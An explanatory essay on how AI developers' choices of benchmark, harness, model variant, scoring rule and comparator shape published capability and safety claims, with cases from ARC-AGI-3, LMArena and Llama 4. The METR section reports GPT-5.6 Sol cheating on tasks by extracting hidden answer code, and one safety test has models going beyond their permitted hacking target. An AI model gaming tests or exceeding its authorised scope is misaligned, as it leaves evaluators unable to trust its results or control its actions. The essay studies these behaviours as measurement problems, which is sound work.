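# Disclosure of benchmarks and comparators in claims about AI capability and safety

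## What a benchmark claim consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure an AI system. Companies that build AI models publish benchmark results when they release a new model, as evidence that it is more capable or safer than others. They usually choose the tests, decide how to run them, and pick which models to compare with their own. These choices matter even when everybody is honest, because the same model can get very different scores on the same test depending on how the test is run.

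A complete claim has six parts: the model version, the benchmark, the test conditions, the score with its uncertainty, the comparator and the conclusion. Test conditions are the settings used to produce the result: the harness, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing power and the scoring rule. The harness is the software that supplies the model with prompts, tools, memory and retries during a test. The model version is also a test condition, but it is listed separately because readers easily overlook it. The comparator is what the developer compares the result with, such as a rival model or a group of people.

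### One claim, part by part

A release announcement is the post or press release in which a developer introduces a model. OpenAI published one for its new model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Near the top, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. The same day, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that built the test, published two results for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

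The model version is nearly the same in all of this, though OpenAI ran its evaluations in its research environment or through its API and warns that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly. The version of the comparator model causes more trouble. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with GPT-4 scores from March 2023. By then OpenAI had released newer versions of GPT-4, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks on which both had been tested, as Chan pointed out in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024).

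The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, is a collection of small turn-based puzzle games on a coloured grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the test, defines the score for each level as (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a typical successful human needed and a is the number the AI needed. If the human took 10 actions and the AI took 20, the AI gets 25% for the level; if it took 100, it gets 1%. Beating the human earns a small, capped bonus, later levels count more than early ones, and the final score is the average over all games. Astra's score of 62.7% therefore reflects how efficiently it played as well as how often it won, and it may have won more than 62.7% of the games while using more actions than the human did.

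The two figures come from different test conditions. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains what these features do. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old messages, used "compaction", which replaces the older part of the record with a summary. With those two changes, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

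ARC Prize at first resisted this. Its paper rules out special harnesses for official scores, arguing that a future general intelligence should not need them. After OpenAI's July post, ARC Prize replied that a uniform set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. By September it was publishing both results with labels. That seems right, since the two serve different purposes. Ranking models requires the same interface for all of them, but someone who wants to know what a customer can get out of Astra should look at its results with the memory features OpenAI sells with it. OpenAI did not build these general features for this test, but the 99.9% is a score for the model plus OpenAI's memory management.

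The harness is also not the only difference between the two figures. Astra has a setting for reasoning effort, which governs how much it reasons before it acts, and ARC Prize tried six levels:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
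| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 62.7% comes from "max" effort and the 99.9% from "high". At equal effort, the change of harness adds 36 points at max and 45 at high. OpenAI says in its announcement that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", so its headline result (the figure a developer puts forward in an announcement) is the best of several. This is a mild case of selective reporting, which means publishing only some results, chosen after seeing them all. It did little harm here, because OpenAI stated the rule and ARC Prize published the other results. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an earlier draft OpenAI sent to journalists had 98.6%. That is ARC Prize's figure for max effort, which suggests that OpenAI switched from the max result to the high one. The company did not explicitly confirm this. It told Forlini that adjustments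 between draft and final version are normal, pointed to ARC Prize's finding of 99.9%, and said that the harness and the reasoning level are among the factors that affect evaluations.

OpenAI's results table has no margins of error. A spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact saved state of the model, the harness and the run. The noise could be larger for ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize's policy is to run each configuration only once, and its test set for commercial models has 55 games. Game scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.627 have a standard deviation of at most √(0.627 × 0.373), or 0.48. If we treat the 55 games as a random sample of such games, dividing by √55 gives a standard error of at most 6.5 points, so the usual 95% margin is at most about 13 points either way. The gap between the harnesses is far too big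 for this noise to explain. But noise could explain a rival scoring two or three points below Astra on the Standard harness. It could also explain why Astra scored twice as high there with no reasoning as with low effort, and one run per setting is not enough to rule that out.

The comparator is the weakest part of the claim. OpenAI's table compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both of which came from the Standard harness. OpenAI discloses Astra's harness in a footnote but does not say there that the other two models ran under a different one. The mixed comparison spread widely in the press, and TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had repeated it too. The table shows Astra leading Sol by 92 points, but the lead is smaller when both models run under the same conditions. With the Standard harness,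 Astra leads by 62.7% to 7.8%, or 55 points. With OpenAI's memory settings, it leads by 99.9% to 38.3%, or 62 points, though this is only a rough guide because Sol's figure comes from the public games and Astra's from the unpublished ones.

Opus 5 is harder to compare with Astra. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that ARC Prize tested the model on these games only at high effort because the testing window was short. The closest comparison is at high effort on the same harness, where Astra scored 54.8% and Opus 5 scored 30.2%, but even that is loose because each company decides what "high" means. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level. Astra may well be better at these games, but OpenAI's row does not establish by how much.

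The last part of a benchmark claim is the conclusion drawn from the score. With the Provider Adapter harness, "saturates" is accurate, because Astra scores within about three points of the top at every effort level and the test no longer distinguishes the model's weakest setting from its strongest. With the Standard harness, more than a third of the scale remains above Astra's score. Neither figure is enough to support a wider conclusion. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute Stanford HAI, recommends asking what the developer claims, what the developer tested, and whether the two match. It separates a criterion, which a test can measure directly, from a construct such as "intelligence", which a test cannot measure directly. Efficiency at unfamiliar grid puzzles is a criterion, but OpenAI's opening line calls Astra "the world's most intelligent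 and aligned model", which is a claim about two constructs, intelligence and alignment. ARC Prize is more careful. It calls the result meaningful progress but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its puzzles have fixed, closed-ended rules, unlike most real-world problems.

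### Kinds of comparator

Seven kinds of comparator turn up in claims about AI, and a reader can learn something different from each.

| Comparator | What a reader can learn from it | Example in the Astra announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Rival model | Which model to choose now | Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, 30.2% |
| Predecessor | How far the developer has advanced | GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, 7.8% |
| Human group | Whether the model does as well as those people | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels |
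| Existing tool | What the model adds to what users already have | None in the results table |
| Index | How the model stands over many tests combined | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: 61.2, against 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Target | Whether the developer reached the level it had set itself | None in the results table |
| Threshold | Whether the danger calls for more safeguards | The "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own safety framework |

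A developer can support a claim with accurate results against one kind of comparator, even when results against another kind would undermine it. Astra is far ahead of its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3, but on the index in the same announcement it is 0.3 points ahead of that predecessor and 4.5 points behind a rival from Anthropic. The index results are hard to reconcile with the phrase "the world's most intelligent".

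The human group needs particular care, because "human level" on ARC-AGI-3 can mean at least three things. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it admitted a game only if at least two of ten testers finished it, so the 100% means only that somebody in the group could finish each game. The baseline for efficiency is the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, which leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but the estimate is plausible given how the other two measures are defined. A model that scores 62.7% is well short of human performance by one of these measures and possibly above it by another.

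### Capability claims and safety claims

In a capability claim, the developer wants a high score, so it has good reason to test thoroughly, with plenty of time and its best software. In a safety claim, it may gain from a low score. Some safety tests count misbehaviour. OpenAI marks several rows of the Astra table "lower is better", including a test in which a model faces a hard or impossible hacking task and may go beyond the target it has permission to attack. Without the commercial product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time and Astra never did. Other safety tests measure dangerous ability, such as whether a model helps people make a weapon. Careless testing lowers scores on these tests, and a low score can keep the model under a threshold, the level of dangerous capability or risk at which a developer or a law requires more safeguards.

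One score in the announcement shows how the incentive reverses. OpenAI lists Sol at 5.5% and Astra at 39.0% on a set of recent browser vulnerabilities. According to a footnote, the 5.5% is an artefact of a 300-turn limit, and Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Using the lower figure as the comparator makes Astra's advance look bigger. In an assessment of Sol's own dangers, the same figure would make Sol look about half as capable as it was.

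The way statistical tests are counted can have the same effect. OpenAI once tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of making a biological weapon, and reported no statistically significant effect. Chan objects that the company treated the stages as five unrelated tests, which made the threshold for significance five times stricter, although together they make up one task. With the stages added up, the effect was significant. Correcting for several tests is ordinary practice, and the dispute is over whether these were several tests or one. The stricter threshold gave the more reassuring result here, even though a stricter standard sounds more careful.

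A single score can also support claims about both capability and safety. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI presents this score as an achievement in the same section of the announcement where it says the model has crossed the company's Critical threshold.

### Where claims appear, and who acts on them

Most people meet these figures in a release announcement or in press reports about it. The details belong in the system card, a longer document on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that some developers call a model card or model report, but they are not always there. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card has "barely any details about the evaluation" for an internal OpenAI test of how often Astra makes things up, and omits even the number of test items.

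Customers use the scores to choose a model, and Forlini notes that topping a leaderboard can also help a company hire engineers. Stanford HAI warns that officials already base decisions about regulation, funding and deployment on doubtful readings of benchmarks. Investors are now an audience for the scores too. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidential drafts of a prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells shares to the public.

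*Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), a research note from the financial data firm PitchBook, examines whether the company could justify a valuation of $965 billion. Rolfes gives Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 for quality. A fifth of that mark depends on "moat durability", how well the business can hold off competitors, where Anthropic gets 9.0. The first evidence he cites for this is that its model Claude Opus 4.8 leads OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 69.2% to 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. At least one professional analyst therefore uses benchmark scores when assessing a company, but this is too little to conclude that the lead raised the price. Rolfes writes that "the moat is not the benchmark", puts the half-life of such leads at six to twelve months, and gives more weight to the customers who have built Anthropic's coding product into their work.

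Rolfes is stricter with Anthropic's financial figures than with benchmark results. The company's operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter excludes the cost of paying staff in shares, so it is a non-GAAP measure, one that a company defines itself outside generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). Rolfes looks to the prospectus for a reconciliation, a table showing each adjustment between the company's figure and the nearest standard one, to see whether there is still a profit under GAAP. He gives neither the harness nor the number of attempts for the 10.6-point lead on SWE-bench Pro.

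## How the choice of test, conditions and comparator changes the result

A ten-point lead like the one Rolfes cites may come from a better model or from the developer's choices about the test. Somebody has to make these choices, and there can be good reasons for most of them. Branford and Kraft argue in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that much of the harm from benchmarks comes from normal practices that people can defend individually.

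### Which variant of the model

Towards the end of development, a company usually has several candidate versions of a model that differ in the last stages of training. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions, and each score equals the true ability plus independent noise from the same normal distribution. The average of the ten scores will be about right, but the highest will, on average, be 1.54 standard deviations too high. With 27 versions, the excess is about 2 standard deviations. A company that publishes its best score will therefore tend to overstate the model's ability, even without cheating.

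Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies tested multiple unreleased variants of their models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site published a score only for the version that a developer went on to release. A statistical model calculates these scores from the votes, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes. The researchers collected data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. In a sample from January to March 2025, they counted 27 unreleased variants from Meta, which was about to launch its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic labs.

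A developer gains more from this when the scores are more widely spread. In their simulations, Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another, which would require standard deviations of roughly 65 and 27 points. LMArena, the organisation behind the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. LMArena is right about the simulation, which can show that the bias exists but not how large it is.

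The researchers' experiment on the live site is better evidence. They submitted the same model twice under different names without telling LMArena. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, the noise has a standard deviation of about 11 points. The table applies both estimates of the noise to equally good variants.

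| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best score | With noise of 5 points | With noise of 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations | 3 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

LMArena replies that the 17-point gap is within statistical noise because the two margins of error overlap. This is true but a weak defence, because a company that publishes the best of several scores benefits from noise. LMArena's stronger argument is that votes keep coming in after the release, and these new votes are free of selection. If old and new votes count equally, an 11-point excess at 3,000 votes falls to 6.6 points after 2,000 more votes and to 5.5 after 3,000 more. This corrects the leaderboard within weeks, but too late for the launch-day announcement. LMArena also promised to mark a new score as "provisional" until it has 2,000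 fresh votes, but only if the developer tested more than ten variants in parallel. A developer that tests exactly ten avoids the label and still gets about three quarters of the advantage of testing 27.

The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the site, describe an unstated policy that favoured a few large developers. LMArena answers that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere. But the number of variants behind each published score was not public, and the researchers had to work it out from scraped data. LMArena stressed in its first response that it publishes only the score of the model the developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this does not address the main point, because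 a developer can see all the scores before deciding which model to release.

Private testing has a legitimate purpose, as Singh and colleagues accept. Variants often differ, and a developer should want to release the best one. When the researchers submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, the scores were 38 points apart, and some of that gap may have reflected a real difference between the versions. LMArena says that it is good to help developers find their best model, which is true as long as the public gets the model that received the score.

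Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick with a score from a different version than the one people could download. In the launch post of 5 April 2025, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", which put it in second place. In a statement Willison quoted on 8 April, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the ranked model was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Neighbouring models often have very similar scores, so the thirty-place gap looks larger than it was. Luck in the voting is still unlikely to explain the gap, since Meta had tuned the ranked version for this kind of contest.

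Meta said that it experiments with many versions. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in the company's favour that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". A careful reader could therefore have noticed that something was different, but not that the downloadable model would do worse. Al-Dahle also said that a more serious rumour, that Meta had trained the models on the test questions, was "simply not true", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*.

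Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was leaving to start his own company and had fallen out with Meta's management, but his account fits LMArena's findings. Fortune (2026) also writes that Meta later admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions. This means that a buyer could not have downloaded any single model that achieved all the scores Meta published, though it does not confirm the rumour about training on test questions.

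### Which benchmarks

Developers can make a model look better by choosing which benchmarks to report, just as they can by choosing among variants. Suppose two models tie on average over 20 benchmarks, and the differences between their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points. On the five benchmarks that most favour the first model, its expected leads are 5.6, 4.2, 3.4, 2.8 and 2.2 points. If its developer reports only those five, the model appears to lead by an average of 3.6 points. The other developer can report its own model's best five and show the same average lead, and both sets of figures would be accurate.

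*Fugu vs GLM-5.2 vs Mythos* (2026), by the journalist Akshita Singh, collects benchmark figures published by three companies. Fugu Ultra, from Japan's Sakana AI, beats Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by 1.7 points on a test of command-line work, 0.9 points on science questions and 0.5 points on reading scientific charts, an average lead of 1.0 point. But Claude Mythos is 6.6 points ahead on SWE-Bench Pro, and including that result turns Fugu's average lead into a deficit of 0.9 points. The table has no Fugu result for five of its ten benchmarks, and a reader cannot tell whether Sakana ran those tests.

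Another problem with the comparison is that Fugu is a system that passes each task to whichever of several models suits it best, and it is being compared with a single model. That may be fair for a customer who only wants the job done, but not for somebody asking which company has trained the best model.

Developers have good reasons to leave some benchmarks out. A test may be saturated, irrelevant to the model's purpose, or broken. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that this test, a set of 500 real software problems, rejects some correct solutions. Every leading model OpenAI tried could also reproduce the original human fix for some problems, which suggests the answers were in their training data. These are strong reasons for every developer to drop the benchmark. But a developer can usually find some fault with a test on which its model did badly, and outsiders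 rarely know whether it noticed the fault before or after seeing the score.

### Which harness, host and number of attempts

The harness matters most when a model has to work through many steps. *Why benchmarking is hard*, a post by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, reports that switching the harness (which Epoch calls a scaffold) changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. Either change is bigger than the lead Rolfes cites on a related test, so a difference in harness could in principle account for the whole lead. The harness contributed even more to OpenAI's 99.9% score for Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

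Like ARC Prize, Epoch sees a use for both a standard harness and one built around the model. But if a developer keeps adjusting the harness until the score stops rising, the harness becomes fitted to that test, and the gain may not carry over to a customer's work.

Errors in the test environment can also change the result. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small programming model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench because the test files included the project's later history, where the model looked up the fixes. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the result attracted attention for several days before a programmer spotted the flaw.

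The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. Many firms host open models, whose files anyone can download, and charge for access. Epoch tested the open model GLM-4.6 through 15 such services on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The Decoder, reading from Epoch's chart, puts the best services at around 80% and the worst below 40%. Some services cut answers short, returned nothing or refused requests when busy. Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them wrong, which it does not normally do in its published scores. The 40-point gap therefore reflects the services more than the model. A developer that tests a rival's open model through a bad service and doesn't check for errors could make that model look half as good as it is.

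Scores on simpler tests vary less with the test conditions. Epoch varied the wording of the instructions and the randomness setting for one OpenAI model on GPQA Diamond. The scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and Epoch found no statistically significant difference between them. With 198 questions and a score near 77%, the standard error of one run is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 points, so a 6-point range across several settings is not surprising. Epoch also found that the scores developers publish on this benchmark match those from independent runs, so not all self-reported scores are inflated.

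Giving a model several attempts at each task can raise its score a lot or hardly at all, depending on how the developer counts them. Suppose a model solves each task 40% of the time. If the developer runs every task five times and averages the results, the expected score stays at 40%, with less noise. If the developer counts a task as solved when at least one of the five attempts succeeds, the expected score rises to 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. This calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard and attempts are independent. Models tend to fail the same hard tasks repeatedly, so the real gain would be smaller, but it could still be large.

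Developers often change these conditions. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes how Anthropic's use of SWE-bench Verified changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a planning tool. For Claude 4, Anthropic removed the tool and switched off the model's reasoning. It switched reasoning back on for Opus 4.6 and averaged 25 runs, then went back to five runs for Opus 4.7, at maximum reasoning effort. The writer, who also wrote OpenAI's post about the benchmark's flaws, concludes that most of the scores in one Anthropic table of successive models are not comparable. Some of these changes matter more than others. Averaging 25 runs instead of five cuts the noise in the average score by more than half but does not raise the expected score. An extra tool or more reasoning can raise it, and a reader comparing two generations of Claude will mistake the increase for progress in the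 model.

OpenAI changed its test conditions on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. For its model o1 it took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and for o3 the most common among eight. With GPT-5 it apparently stopped voting and allowed tools. OpenAI warned in a footnote against directly comparing results with and without tools. The writer thinks such changes often have innocent causes. For example, a team rushing to launch a model may find that three of ten planned runs are invalid, and report an average of five rather than start again.

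### Which tasks count

OpenAI reported o3's result on SWE-bench Verified from 477 of the 500 tasks, because it had trouble getting the other 23 to run on its systems. A model that solves 70% of the 477 tasks has solved 334. Its score on all 500 would be 66.8% if it failed the other 23 and 71.4% if it solved them. Leaving those tasks out can therefore raise this model's score by at most 3.2 points. That is small compared with the effect of the harness, but it is enough to change which of two models with close scores ranks higher.

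According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, OpenAI used the same 477 tasks from o3-mini until it retired the benchmark. This let it compare each new model with the one before on the same tasks, but its scores were never quite comparable with those of companies that ran all 500. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the full set from Claude 4 onwards.

Larger omissions leave much more room for error. OSWorld 2.0 is a benchmark of 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from a pile of receipts. A typical task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on AI agents that learn by exploring new software, reports results for only the 82 tasks in the "offline" subset. The missing 26 tasks make up 24% of the benchmark, so the score on the full set could vary by up to 24 points depending on how the agent did on them. The paper discloses that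 it used the subset, and comparisons within the subset are sound, but comparing its scores with scores from all 108 tasks would be misleading.

The same paper handled a failed test well. One task's setup broke down and left no valid score, so the researchers counted it as zero for both the baseline and the improved system. This can lower each score by at most 1.2 points. Dropping the task would also have been defensible, but a developer that drops failed runs has to decide which failures were the model's fault, and it has a stake in that decision.

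### Which scoring rule

OSWorld 2.0 can produce two very different scores from the same runs. Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints, and a model can earn partial credit on each task. The partial score is the average share of credit earned across all tasks, while the full-completion score is the percentage of tasks that earned full credit. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, reports a partial score of 54.8% but a full-completion score of only 20.6% for the best model it tested, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus therefore earned an average of about 43% of the credit on the tasks it failed to finish ((54.8 − 20.6) / 79.4).

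Partial credit and full completion are both useful measures. The paper adopts partial credit because pass-or-fail scoring gives the same zero to a model that achieves nothing and to one that misses only the last check. Partial credit therefore helps researchers see progress on hard tasks. However, someone who wants an expense claim filed may get little from one that is 43% complete, and the paper uses full completion as its main measure. It also finds that the full completion rate falls towards zero on the longest tasks, while partial scores stay high.

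The choice of metric can change which model ranks first. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a paper on a family of models for operating computers, reports 21.2% completion and a 53.3% partial score for its largest model. The model leads Opus 4.8 by 0.6 points on completion and trails it by 1.5 points on partial credit. Neither lead means much, since the test has 108 tasks and 0.6 points is less than one task. Each company could still cite a correct figure to claim first place.

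Scoring had a much bigger effect when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways, each treating the cheating attempts differently.

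| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not stated |

Sol's highest figure, 270 hours, is more than twenty times its lowest, 11.3 hours, although the model and its answers are the same. The lower figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. At 270 hours, Sol would appear able to do nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

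Counting cheating as success is hard to defend if the question is whether the model can do the work. Counting it as failure is more sensible, but the model might have managed some of those tasks without cheating, so 11.3 hours could be too low. Excluding the cheating attempts removes several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval becomes very wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond existing models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

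METR had little reason to favour Sol, so this example shows how much a result can depend on judgement even when the judgement is honest. METR was not fully independent of OpenAI, whose communications and legal team had to approve the post, but it says the review did not change its conclusions. A developer in the same position could have published any one of the three figures alone and given a plausible explanation for it. Readers know how sensitive the measurement is to that judgement only because METR published all three.

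### Which rivals, and at what settings

How good a score looks also depends on the scores it is compared with. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes how developers can choose the competitors, test those competitors themselves, and then choose which benchmarks to report. Choosing competitors can be reasonable. A company that sells a small, cheap model should compare it with other small, cheap models, and a rival released the day before a launch may be impossible to include. But an old version of a rival is easier to beat, as Chan found with Anthropic's use of early GPT-4 scores.

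A developer that tests rival models itself, instead of copying scores reported elsewhere, can put every model under the same conditions. But it knows how to get the best out of its own model and has no commercial reason to work as hard on a rival's. Stoltz and colleagues describe an attempt by other researchers to replicate seven papers that claimed reinforcement learning, a training method, had improved models' reasoning. The gains did not appear, because the papers had given the models much lower scores before this training than others had reported for them. If a model really scores 60% before training and 61% after, but the researchers record the first score as 50%, a gain of one point becomes a gain of eleven.

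A comparator may also lack tools that the new system has. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets a model work on OSWorld 2.0 by typing commands as well as by clicking, while the main official baselines typically only operate the screen. The paper states this difference plainly. The comparison is a fair way to show that the extra tools help, but it would be poor evidence that the underlying model is better.

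The best count of weak comparators comes from outside the AI industry. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), the physicists McGreivy and Hakim reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve the equations describing fluids. Standard programs can already do this, so the appeal of machine learning is speed. They searched for every article that compared its speed with that of a standard method and found 82, of which 76 claimed that machine learning was faster.

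McGreivy and Hakim checked whether each of the 76 papers had followed two rules. The first is that the machine-learning method and the standard one must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard program divides space into a grid, and it runs faster but less accurately on a coarser grid. If a researcher compares a rough machine-learning answer with a standard program on a very fine grid, the standard program looks slow because it is producing a more accurate answer. McGreivy and Hakim point out that this kind of comparison could make a program seem far faster than itself, if it ran on a coarse grid in one test and a fine grid in the other. The second rule is that the standard method must be an efficient one for the problem.

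By this test, 60 of the 76 articles (79%) used a weak comparator, 14 used a fair one, and two were doubtful. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller gains. McGreivy and Hakim also reran ten of the comparisons with a stronger standard method. The stronger method was at least a hundred times faster than the article's comparator in nine cases, and it beat the machine-learning program in seven.

These figures do not measure how often AI companies use weak comparators. The review covers academic work in one field, its two authors made the judgements themselves, and they chose mainly well-known articles to rerun. But the first rule carries over easily to AI models, which often score higher when they have more time and computing power. A developer breaks it by running its own model at maximum effort and a rival's at a lower-effort setting. Some of the researchers under review probably did not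 know that a faster standard method existed, since choosing one takes expertise. Ignorance cannot explain every case, though, because three of the articles gave the result against a weaker comparator in the abstract and the result against a stronger one further down or in an appendix.

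## What developers publish and what they leave out

Readers can still find a less flattering comparison that a researcher has put in an appendix, but an AI developer can leave a result out altogether, and outsiders may never learn that it exists.

### Which benchmarks reach the announcement

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark they found in the announcements of 139 model releases from 2025. The models came from 11 prominent developers, seven Western (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) and four Chinese. The developers cited at least one benchmark for 112 of the releases, and 231 different benchmarks in total.

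Of these 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. By subtraction, 17 appeared in announcements from six or more of the 11 developers. The most common benchmark, the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of announcements. The chance that two randomly chosen announcements both include it is therefore roughly 0.468², or 22%. For the tenth most common benchmark, the chance is about 6%.

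These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because a benchmark that one developer cited once counts as much as AIME. Yet 74.5% of the announcements cited at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The dataset also includes models that produce images, audio or video, and nobody would expect developers to use the same tests for those as for a programming model.

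Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems that its creators call a test of coding, but developers presented it as a coding test in only 53.7% of the announcements that used it. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes called it a test of reasoning, xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba sometimes listed it under "text". Not all of these labels mislead, since solving a programming problem takes reasoning. But a customer who sees a high score under "reasoning" may also expect the model to be good at law or planning, and a programming test is poor evidence of that.

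Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own model, 19 of which came out in 2025. OpenAI alone cited ten of its own.

They conclude that benchmarks in announcements now serve less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices". The data fit that reading but do not prove it, because the study records only what developers published, not which other tests they ran or how the models did on them. The study covers a single year, so it cannot show whether selection is getting worse. The paper also dates SWE-bench Verified to 2025, although OpenAI published it in August 2024. This error distorts the paper's figures on how quickly developers take up new tests, but not the shares given here.

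None of the 231 benchmarks in the study measures bias, harm or safety, but the study covers only announcements from 2025. It leaves out system cards, where a developer may report many more tests, and this omission matters most for safety. By September 2026, OpenAI had included several safety tests in its announcement of Astra.

### Whether the published scores are accurate

Even if developers publish only some of their scores, those scores could still be accurate. Epoch AI checked this for the science test GPQA Diamond. For each of eight developers, it took the best-performing model it had tested and compared the published score with the score from its own runs.

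| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
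| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

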